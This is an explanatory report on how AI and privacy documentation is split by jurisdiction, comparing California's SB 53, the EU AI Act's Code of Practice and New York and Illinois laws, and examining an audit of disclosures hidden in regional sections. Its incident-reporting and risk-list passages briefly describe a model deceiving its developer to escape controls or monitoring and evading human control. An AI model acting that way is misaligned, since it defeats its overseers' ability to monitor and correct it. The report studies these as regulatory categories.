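# Region-specific sections in AI model documentation and who they reach

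## Why AI model documentation is divided by region

Companies that build large AI models publish documents describing what a model can do, how they tested it, what harm it might cause and which safeguards are in place. Some of these are *general documents*, written for all readers. Companies write others to comply with one jurisdiction's law, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) or the European Union's AI Act, with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A *regional section* is a document of this second kind, or a passage in a longer document that is labelled for one jurisdiction.

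Privacy policies had regional sections years before AI documentation did. Suppose a reader in Ohio opens the privacy policy of Thomson Reuters, the information-services company, to find out whether it sells personal data. In the general part, she reads that its services "may constitute a 'sale' of personal information" under "some local privacy laws". A later section, addressed to Californians, has tables confirming that the company sells personal information in ten of the twelve categories that California law defines. She will miss them if she assumes the section does not concern her. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, an audit of 123 companies' privacy policies, calls this "jurisdiction-siloed disclosure", where a company describes a practice specifically only in a regional section and leaves the general text vague. The policy does not make clear whether Thomson Reuters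 sells Ohioans' data on the same terms. Brackin infers from the company's line of business that it does, but did not measure how many readers skip such sections.

### From privacy policies to AI models

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which covers data such as fingerprints and face scans, in 2008. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) at the start of 2020. Each of these laws protects people in one place and requires companies to tell them certain things. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, traced the effect through more than 50,000 policies from 1996 to 2021. The share that singled out Europeans rose from 37% to 56% after the GDPR, and the share that singled out Californians rose from 34% to 54% after the CCPA. These percentages are estimates, because a text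 classifier trained on 2016 policies did the labelling. Policies that added a mention of the CCPA grew by an average of 1,104 words between December 2019 and June 2020, while the rest showed no significant change in length.

Brackin points out that the CCPA specifies what a company must disclose but not where, so the separate California section is an industry habit. The statute does allow for one. The passage quoted on Spirion's *Privacy Policy* page places the disclosures in the online privacy policy "and in any California-specific description of consumers' privacy rights", where "any" makes the description optional. If a company has such a description on its website, the regulation reproduced on Prighter's *Privacy Policy* page requires it to include the privacy policy there, so a Californian who starts from the California page should reach the whole policy. Neither passage helps an Ohioan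 who starts at the top of the general text and stops at the California heading.

AI developers adopted the same practice in their own privacy documents. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected these documents from 11 developers up to August 2025 and found regional text in several forms. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic's policy has a section for residents of Brazil, and Meta publishes supplementary UK terms for its AI products. Only Meta mentions Illinois, in terms that forbid users to upload images of people living in Illinois or Texas unless the user has legal authority to consent for them.

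Companies also change these regional sections over time. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data to train xAI's Grok model. About three months later, xAI added a Europe section to its policy, and in February 2025 it moved the European rights into an addendum. OpenAI changed the heading "California privacy rights" to "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced "CCPA" in the text with "local law". Someone in Ohio who would have skipped the old section might well open the renamed one, but would find it harder to tell which law it refers to and whether that law covers them.

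Documents about what a model can do and what risks it carries began to divide by region in 2025. Until then they were largely voluntary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had a policy on extreme risks since 2023 and publishes a detailed report with each new model, and other laboratories adopted similar practices. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that EU rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later. On September 29, 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom described it as a blueprint for other states. If other states follow, the number of regional documents could grow quickly.

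Anthropic responded to SB 53 with a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI (2026) took a similar approach on May 28, 2026, with a single framework for both California and the EU.

### The documents

A newcomer will meet six types.

| Document | Contents | Why it exists | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at release | Custom, though it can also serve to meet SB 53 | Anyone |
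| Voluntary safety policy | The developer's own rules for severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The developer's choice | Anyone |
| Compliance framework | How the developer manages severe risks, in the terms of a law | SB 53; EU Code of Practice | Anyone, under SB 53; under the Code, the European AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
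| Transparency report | Basic facts about a new frontier model and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments | SB 53 | Anyone |
| Model Report | The detailed case for regarding a model's risks as acceptable, with test results | EU Code of Practice | The European AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Training-data summary | A description of the data behind a model | A separate California statute; EU AI Act | Anyone |

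The California entries follow the text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, except for the training-data duty. That duty predates SB 53 and appears in the summary of existing law at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The entries for the Code follow the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code.

A document's name does not reliably show who receives it. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card, so meeting the California requirement may not produce a separate California document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, uses "Model Report" and "Transparency Report" as two names for the same thing. But under the Code, developers give the Model Report to a regulator, normally without redactions, while SB 53 requires them to post the transparency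 report on the web.

Both companies give scope as the reason for keeping a compliance framework alongside a voluntary policy that covers much of the same ground. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy free to go beyond the regulations or differ from them, and OpenAI's voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes. There is probably a legal motive too, though neither company mentions one. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, must justify any material change within 30 days, and faces civil penalties for violations. A careful lawyer would want the framework to promise little more than the law requires, and would put more ambitious commitments in a separate document. Upkeep is another reason to separate them. Writing about privacy documents, Tao and colleagues suggest that a company can revise a regional supplement without reopening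 the main text.

### Three kinds of division

The simplest way to divide documentation by region is to put a labelled section inside one document, like the California section of the Thomson Reuters policy. Every reader opens the same file and can scroll to the section, but people outside the region skip it. To fix this, the company only has to move a sentence out of the section.

If a developer covers one law in a separate compliance framework, someone who reads the entire system card may not know the framework exists unless the developer links to it. The two documents can also come to define the same risk differently and change on different dates, and a reader who knows only one of them cannot tell. Tao and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern about AI developers' privacy documents, where information spread over many files is harder to find and piece together.

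Some filings go only to a regulator, so the public cannot read them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default, and it exempts those reports from the state's public-records law. The reports are therefore closed to Californians as well as to people and governments elsewhere. A Model Report can also be limited to a regulator, because the Code lets a developer provide it through either a public link or a secure channel. The Code calls for a published summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

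### Substance and procedure

Much regional text is harmless, and Brackin's distinction between substantive and procedural disclosure helps identify it. A *substantive disclosure* states what a company or its model does, or what risk it carries. A *procedural disclosure* explains how people in one jurisdiction can use a right or contact an authority. In a privacy policy, "we sell your personal information" is substantive, and the link Californians use to opt out of the sale is procedural. Texans have no use for the Irish Data Protection Commission's address, so they lose nothing if it appears only in a European section.

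The same distinction between substantive and procedural information applies to AI documentation. A finding that a model gave testers meaningful help towards a biological weapon would be substantive, and it would matter wherever people can use the model. Instructions for reporting a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services are procedural.

Some sentences are both procedural and substantive. A "right to opt out of sale" in a California section reads as procedure, but it also implies that the company sells data. Brackin counts it as substantive when the general text has no equivalent.

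Some substantive statements also belong in a regional section, because the practices they describe apply only in that region. Brackin gives the example of a company that keeps Europeans' data in Ireland and Germany and handles other people's data differently. This reason for a regional section should be weaker for AI models than for personal data. A developer may withhold a feature or delay a release in one region, but if it offers the same model with the same safeguards in Ohio and California, any dangerous capability is present in both.

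### What it takes to reach a reader

In this report, a published disclosure has reached a person if the text is accessible to them, they have found it, and they see that it applies to them.

A filing that only regulators can see fails the accessibility test, so the other two tests don't come up. Anyone with an internet connection can access a compliance framework on a developer's website, but an Ohioan who has never heard of SB 53 may not find it. The Thomson Reuters tables can fail even after she finds them, because she may read every row and reasonably conclude that the company sells Californians' data but not hers. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) described a related difficulty when it explained why its draft CCPA rules should fit with other jurisdictions' laws, which was partly for the sake of consumers "who may not understand which laws apply to them". People who are unsure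 which law covers them can't easily tell from a heading that names a law whether the text below it concerns them.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI documents. Readers of privacy policies are mostly consumers in a hurry. System cards and compliance frameworks probably attract more researchers, journalists, officials and corporate buyers, who have more reason to search and more practice at it.

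### Hiding or revealing

Wagner thought that tailoring policies to Europeans and Californians might leave other audiences without the same protections, and Brackin argues that those audiences lose information too. However, *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal et al., 2018) compared privacy policies from before and after the regulation and found that 25.22% of EU policies and 19.4% of policies in a global set had become more specific about data practices. The law seems to have left many readers outside Europe better informed, because companies rewrote text that everyone sees, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

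SB 53 could work the same way. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks on the open web, where people outside California can read them too. Anthropic argues that a legal duty stops companies from quietly dropping transparency practices they adopted voluntarily.

Much of the disagreement arises because people compare regional sections with different alternatives. The California tables at Thomson Reuters serve the Ohio reader worse than a plain sentence in the general text would, but better than what she would have had if California had passed no law, which might be only the vague sentence about local privacy laws. The plain sentence is the fair comparison for a developer, because it controls its own layout. A legislature deciding whether to require disclosure at all has to consider what companies would have published without the law.

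## Working out who each law says must be told

A developer deciding where to put a disclosure first needs a list of what each law requires. For each disclosure, the list should record the content, the recipient, the deadline, the redactions the law allows and any rule about where the text must appear. The list has to cover the AI Act, the Code of Practice, SB 53 and California's AB 2013, which concerns training data. It should also include New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), since both take effect on January 1, 2027.

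| Law and disclosure | Recipient | Timing | Permitted redactions | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities | On request | None listed, but recipients must keep it confidential | No rule |
| AI Act: documentation for companies building on the model | Those companies | Ongoing; under the Code, further answers within 14 days | Trade secrets, confidential business information | No rule |
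| AI Act: summary of training content | Public | For each model on the EU market | Less detail on some sources, to protect trade secrets | "Publicly available" |
| AI Act: serious incidents | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Those that other EU law requires | Regulators only |
| Code: framework | AI Office | Within 5 business days of internal approval | None | No rule |
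| Code: Model Report | AI Office | By market release, with a possible delay of 15 business days | Only those that national-security law requires | Public link or secure channel |
| Code, Measure 10.2: summaries of the framework and Model Report | Public, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No deadline | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Website, as an example |
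| SB 53: framework | Public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | "Clearly and conspicuously" on the developer's website |
| SB 53: transparency report | Public | Before or at release | Same as for the framework | Same, or inside a system card |
| SB 53: summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months by default | None listed | Regulator only |
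| SB 53: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | None listed | Regulator only |
| AB 2013: training-data documentation | Public | Before release to Californians | Check the statute | Developer's website |
| RAISE Act: framework and transparency reports | Public | From January 1, 2027 | Check the statute and state rules | Check the statute and state rules |
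| RAISE Act: critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | From January 1, 2027 | Check the statute and state rules | Regulator only |
| SB 315: yearly independent audit | Public gets a summary and redacted report; the state emergency agency and attorney general get the redacted report | Within 30 days of receiving the report | Close to SB 53 | "Conspicuously" on the developer's website |
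| SB 315: critical safety incidents | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours to police or a safety agency if there is imminent danger | Check the statute | Regulators only |

The AI Act rows follow the European Commission's *Article 53* and the European Union's *Article 55*. The Code rows draw on its safety chapter and the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*. The SB 53 rows follow the statute as the California Legislature published it, with a summary of AB 2013 at the top. The New York and Illinois rows rely on secondary accounts, namely Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, DLA Piper (2026), Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* and a summary by the government IT supplier Carahsoft. Anyone drafting documents for those states should work from the statutes themselves.

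The Code is voluntary, so its requirements bind only the companies that have signed it. A company that hasn't signed must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying with the Act.

### Which developers the laws cover

The EU and California both use training computation as a rough measure of a model's potential risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives two thresholds. A model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations, and its developer must then make the disclosures in Article 53. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and Article 55 also applies. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the same figure for the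 RAISE Act. A model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore need a Model Report under the Code but no transparency report under SB 53.

Both thresholds may change. The Commission says the 10^25 figure is under review. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. California's threshold might instead prove too high, because it measures computation rather than ability. A company that learns to train more efficiently could release a stronger model that falls below 10^26 and owe California no transparency report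 for it.

SB 53 also has a revenue test. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments and report on internal use. A smaller company with a frontier model must still publish a transparency report, but the report requires only seven items, none of which is a finding about risk: the company's web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The statute's civil penalty also applies only to large developers.

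### Dates, penalties and federal law

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives the start of EU enforcement as August 2, 2026 for new models and a year later for models already on the market. The EU has since amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, but the Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no changes to Article 53 or to the article on fines.

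The framework and audit duties in Illinois's law start on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and explain each deviation. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, so from 2028 an Illinois document may be the best place for outsiders anywhere to learn whether a company follows its own framework.

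New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The changes bring the act closer to SB 53, though *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some remaining provisions as a marked departure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. New York's disclosure duties could therefore change without a new statute.

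The maximum penalties differ widely. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments cut this from $10 million. Carahsoft gives the Illinois limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The US state laws therefore make more risk information public than the European system, which sends most of it to regulators, but carry much smaller maximum fines.

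Federal law could displace all the state entries. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute without an act of Congress or a court ruling, and both New York and Illinois went on legislating in 2026. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. A successful challenge could make a required disclosure optional, so a developer should recheck the federal position before each release.

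### The public and the regulators

AB 2013, like SB 53, produces documents that people outside California can read. It applies when a company releases a system to Californians, but the company must post the documentation on its website. The main legal distinction in AI documentation is between what companies must tell the public and what they must tell regulators, and on most points Californians get the same information as the rest of the public.

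European law requires developers to disclose the most to authorities and the least to the public. Article 55 requires them to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but not to publish anything about risk. The technical documentation under Article 53 goes to authorities on request, and the Code only encourages signatories to consider making it public. Even the AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose when it requests items on the Code's documentation form, and it can request only those it strictly needs.

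Developers must send the AI Office a Model Report even without such a request, and it is far more detailed than anything SB 53 makes public. It must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail, and describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Readers of those summaries can learn what the developer concluded, whereas the AI Office can use the samples to check some of the conclusions for itself.

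Measure 10.2 is the closest the Code comes to requiring publication of risk findings, but it applies only when publication is necessary. Signatories must then publish a summary of the Model Report that describes the assessment results and safeguards at a high level. A general public interest in knowing does not meet this condition. The Measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so in practice the signatory makes the first judgement.

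There is a reasonable case that publication is nearly always necessary. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a risk assessment only if they can read it, and one of the Code's recitals asks signatories to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company could reply that the AI Office already has the full report and can find the mistakes itself. The company's reading will probably prevail, because outsiders cannot point to a finding they have never seen. The Measure also exempts any model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, which can be one that was on the market before the Code existed. A developer could therefore release several comparable models in a row without having to publish a summary for any of them.

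California has its own *regulator-only filings*, including summaries of risk from internal use. According to the bill analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required developers to publish these risk assessments, but late amendments made them confidential. Developers must still explain in their published framework how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

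### Incident reports

The same event can be reportable in one place and not in another. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and nobody is hurt, the Code treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the developer five days to tell the AI Office. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer might not tell California's office.

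SB 53 is broader on one point, because it covers some deception by a model even if no one is hurt. The model must have deceived its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Code's deadlines depend mostly on the harm that followed: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

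Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires the developer to tell the public about an incident. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of the incidents it has reviewed. It may also pass individual reports to the federal government. A system card that describes an incident in a way people can understand therefore goes beyond what either set of rules requires.

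### Business customers and training data

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act entitles companies that build products on a model to enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Under the Code, they can ask for more and should normally get an answer within 14 days. They must keep what they receive confidential, so a firm that makes medical software could know of a weakness in the underlying model that the doctors using the software cannot look up. One stated purpose of the documentation is to help these firms meet their own duties under the Act, so a firm with no European business would probably have a weaker claim to it.

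Training data is the only subject on which the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish information, including those that release their models under open-source licences. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must list their main datasets and describe the material they scraped from the web, naming the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can name the top 5% or the top 1,000. Developers must also state whether they trained on data from users of their own products, which is of interest to users everywhere.

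To protect trade secrets, the template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works, and it requires little detail about licensed data. A novelist could find out that a developer scraped a certain website heavily, but not whether her book was in the training set. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders' questions about unlisted domains, but developers can decline.

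### Where the risk lists differ

A disclosure duty reaches only the risks that the law defines. The Code and SB 53 overlap heavily on weapons, but less so elsewhere.

| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Enabling attacks or accidents | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight |
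| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | The model evades the control of its developer or user |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not listed |
| Other serious crimes | Not listed separately | Conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight |
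| Minimum scale | No figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |

The Code and SB 53 differ most clearly on manipulation. If a signatory found that its model could shift voters' beliefs on a large scale, the finding would belong in its Model Report. SB 53 would not require the signatory to publish the finding, because distorting an election is not among the types of conduct the law lists and need not kill anyone or destroy property. The public would learn of it only if Measure 10.2 applied or the signatory chose to include it in a general document. Manipulation is therefore the most likely of the Code's four named risks to be reported only to regulators.

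The Code and SB 53 also differ on cyberattacks, though less obviously. The Code covers models that make human hackers more dangerous. SB 53 covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so helping a criminal who stays in charge seems to fall outside its definition. A developer that assessed only the risks in SB 53 could publish a compliant report that omits this familiar kind of misuse.

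The Code also requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond those it lists, such as harm to public mental health, privacy and democratic processes. SB 53, by contrast, narrows its definition by excluding information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

### What a developer may leave out

SB 53 permits redactions on several grounds. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and must keep the full text for five years. A reader in any country can therefore see that something is missing. Measure 10.2 lets developers remove material from the European summaries without marking the removals, so a short summary might mean that the developer had little to report or that it removed a lot.

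Regulators do not always receive more than the public. Illinois requires the developer to send the redacted audit report to the state's attorney general and emergency agency, according to DLA Piper, and to post a redacted copy online. Latham & Watkins adds that the developer must keep the unredacted original for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward. Someone in Ohio may therefore be able to read much the same audit report as the Illinois attorney general. The AI Office has stronger access to Model Reports, which signatories may redact only where a national-security law that binds them requires it. The exception also covers other countries' laws, so US secrecy rules could still prevent an American developer from sharing a finding with the AI Office.

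### Where the text has to appear

Brackin observes that the CCPA specifies what a company must disclose but not where, which is only partly true of AI law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, their transparency reports, and the justification for any material change to a framework "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites. Illinois has a similar rule for audit reports. AB 2013 requires posting on the developer's website, but the Legislature's summary doesn't mention prominence. The European texts are looser. Measure 10.2 mentions websites as an example, and Article 53 requires only that the training summary be publicly available, so a developer has to check the Commission's notice for any publishing instructions.

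SB 53's requirement to publish "conspicuously" may be weaker than it appears. The statute does not define the word and has no rules on headings, topic order or links between documents. For transparency reports, the duty to publish conspicuously is in a paragraph that a system card can satisfy, so a risk summary deep inside a very long system card would probably comply. The statute makes no equivalent allowance for the framework.

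Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to label a risk disclosure for one region or to keep it out of its general documents. SB 53 favors disclosure in general documents, because it accepts system cards and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. A company could be in breach if its system card understates a risk that its compliance framework describes plainly, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

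## Testing whether a disclosure appears only in a regional section

Once a developer has listed what each law requires, it can check whether any of the required text appears only in a regional section. Brackin designed a procedure for this and applied it to 123 companies' privacy policies in January 2026. The procedure should work for AI documentation with a few changes, but Brackin's counts cover only privacy policies.

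### The procedure

1. Split the document at its headings, so that each segment stays under the heading a reader would see.
2. Label each segment by subject, such as data sales, biometric data or regional rights.
3. In the regional sections, pick out any text that states a practice, and set aside text that only explains how to use a right.
4. Look in the general text for an equivalent disclosure of each practice. If there is none, the disclosure is jurisdiction-siloed.

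Brackin's policies contained 3,651 segments. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each gave every segment one of 14 labels. Segments kept the label that at least two models chose, and Brackin settled the 47 cases in which no two models agreed.

Errors in the fourth step tend to inflate the count, because the tester counts a disclosure as siloed whenever the search misses its equivalent. Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li (2025), in *Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, used a language model to analyse the policies of 4,896 websites. The model often missed relevant text when given a whole policy, so they split each policy at its headings into pieces of at most 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many policies keep regional sections in panels that open only on a click, so a tester who copies the visible text could miss them.

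The search also has to cover every document that counts as general. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025) hand-coded the privacy policies of 149 firms, including any documents they incorporated by reference. Brackin's audit, which included OpenAI, covered only each company's main English-language policy, so it would have left out OpenAI's separate European privacy policy. Someone testing AI documentation should search the system card, the voluntary safety policy and any documents these link to before concluding that a statement in a compliance framework has no equivalent.

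### What counts as equivalent

Brackin applies three criteria to the general text. It must describe the same practice, not just a broader category that might include it. It must be at least as specific as the regional text. Its wording must also tell a reasonable reader what the company does. Brackin works through three borderline examples.

| Regional text | General text | Equivalent? | Reason |
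|---|---|---|---|
| California: the company sells personal information to third parties "for monetary consideration" | It may share information with advertising partners to deliver relevant ads | No | Companies can share data without selling it, so the reader does not learn that money changes hands |
| Illinois: it collects biometric identifiers, including facial geometry, from uploaded photographs | It uses facial recognition to help people tag friends in photos | No | The reader learns about a feature, but not that the company collects biometric data |
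| EU: people have a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing | It uses automated systems to decide who is eligible for some products, which may affect access to credit, insurance or jobs | Yes | The general text already states the practice and its consequences, and the EU section adds only a right |

The same criteria apply to AI documents. Suppose a compliance framework states that a model helped novices complete a step in growing a dangerous virus, while the system card mentions only "improved biology capabilities". The system card fails on specificity, and probably on clarity too.

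If the general text names a category of data, it counts as equivalent to the regional disclosure only when it is detailed enough for a reasonable reader to realise that the category includes the specific practice. Hedged general wording also counts. Brackin treats "we may sell" as equivalent to "we sell" because both tell the reader that sales can happen.

Most real policies are less clear than the sale example. Under the CCPA, a company "sells" data if it passes it on for money or "other valuable consideration", which can include ordinary advertising arrangements. In *Fighting the Fog*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2021) examined 86 privacy policies from the most popular websites in the United States. Only three said without qualification that the company sold personal information. Another 26 said that some of their advertising or other sharing might legally count as a sale, and ten did not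 address the question. The remaining 47 denied selling data, but 34 of them also described sharing it with advertisers or for advertising.

The equivalence test can flag the more candid of two companies. Suppose both give the same data to the same advertisers and say in their general text that they share data with advertising partners. One adds in its California section that this counts as a sale, while the other denies selling data. The test flags only the first. A tester should therefore record what data each company shares, with whom and in return for what, and compare those facts across the general and regional sections before comparing the legal terms.

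The regional text may be unclear. Chen and colleagues showed 364 Californians excerpts from real policies and asked what each company could do. For example, they asked whether a company could still give a customer's name and address to an advertiser, without receiving revenue, after the customer had opted out of sales. The researchers' legal experts thought it probably could. When the policy described sharing in general as a possible sale, 39% of respondents agreed with the experts, and 31% agreed when it described advertising that way. The respondents were also more educated than Californians overall, with 74% holding a college degree compared with 35%. Copying a sentence from a California section into the general text would show it to readers everywhere, but many still might not understand it.

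### What the audit found

Brackin found 282 potential instances of siloed disclosure in the privacy policies of 77 companies, or 62.6% of the sample. Of these, 73 concerned a company's own collection of data, 69 sales of data, 65 sharing with third parties, 41 sensitive data and 34 automated decisions. The regional text stated the practice outright in 264 instances. In the other 18, Brackin inferred it from a right, such as the right to opt out of sales.

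Of the 123 companies, 105 had regional sections, and 28 of those hid nothing in them because the sections contained only procedures.

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 53.4% to 71.1% for the share of companies with siloed disclosures. The formula it cites gives 53.8% to 70.6%, which makes little difference. Such an interval describes the uncertainty from random sampling, but Brackin chose the companies deliberately, favouring large multinationals with legal departments. The result can't be extended to smaller companies, which might write one short policy for everyone or copy a larger competitor's template.

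Brackin also gives a lower count of 138 instances at 54 companies, or 44% of the sample. This count includes only disclosures about a company's own collection of data and its sharing of data with third parties.

Seven of nine AI companies had siloed disclosures in their privacy policies. With so few companies, the interval runs from 45% to 94%, so the AI industry may be no different from other industries. The figure also doesn't measure how these companies divide their findings on dangerous capabilities among regional sections. Brackin suspects that the pattern in privacy policies spread through compliance software, which supplies templates with a section for each jurisdiction. Few developers write frontier compliance frameworks, and they probably don't use such templates, so the rate for AI documentation could be quite different.

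The audit also found that companies without regional sections disclosed less on average, which complicates the case against these sections. Brackin counted how many of five major subjects each policy covered anywhere in its text. Companies with siloed disclosures covered an average of 4.65, while the 18 companies with no regional sections covered 3.94. Some of those 18, including Adobe and Discord, covered all five for every reader, but most covered fewer. A developer could therefore pass the test by deleting its regional sections without moving their contents, even though this would leave readers worse informed.

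Companies can move the contents of a regional section into the main text. Chen and colleagues found that in 2021 several companies, including Dropbox and Shopify, had no separate California section and included most of the required disclosures in their main text.

### How the criteria work on real policies

Whether the Thomson Reuters disclosure is siloed depends on how a tester defines the practice. The company's general text hedges about sales, while its California tables confirm them in ten categories. If the practice is "sells personal data", the two texts are equivalent under the rule on hedging, and Brackin should not have counted the case. If the practice is "sells these ten categories of data", the general text is far too vague and the disclosure is siloed. The second definition is better, because a reader who knows which categories a company sells can decide what to withhold. But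 the paper presents the hedged wording itself as the problem, which is inconsistent with its own rule.

The dating app Grindr is a weaker case for the same reason. Its general text mentions the kinds of sensitive data involved but says that they "may be considered 'sensitive'" in some jurisdictions. A table in the California section confirms that Grindr has collected them and gives the purposes for each. The hedge in the general text is more about whether the data is legally sensitive than whether Grindr collects it, so a careful reader in Texas would probably learn that Grindr handles data about sexual orientation and would mainly miss the list of purposes. The paper's own list of subjects that appear only in Grindr's regional sections doesn't include sensitive data, perhaps because the models labelled the passage as ordinary data collection.

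Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of images on the public internet, is the only case that Brackin calls verified. Clearview's general text refers to "information derived from the facial appearance of individuals in the photos" and, in a passage on how long it keeps data, to "face vector data". The word "biometric" appears only in a section for Illinois residents. Clearview collects faces from many countries, and six European data protection authorities have fined it. The verification therefore shows that the practice is global, but it doesn't settle whether the general text conceals it. An engineer would recognise "face vector data" as a biometric identifier, but many other readers would not. The answer depends on Brackin's third criterion, clarity to a reasonable reader, which is the most subjective one.

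The gaming platform Roblox had the most instances, 41, and its case is easier to judge. Roblox states in the general text that it personalises ads. In the section for Europeans, it adds that it uses information "from partners" to do so, measures how well the ads work, and markets itself on social media to gain new users. A parent in Ohio would learn none of this from the general text. Brackin accepts, however, that Roblox might really handle Europeans' data differently.

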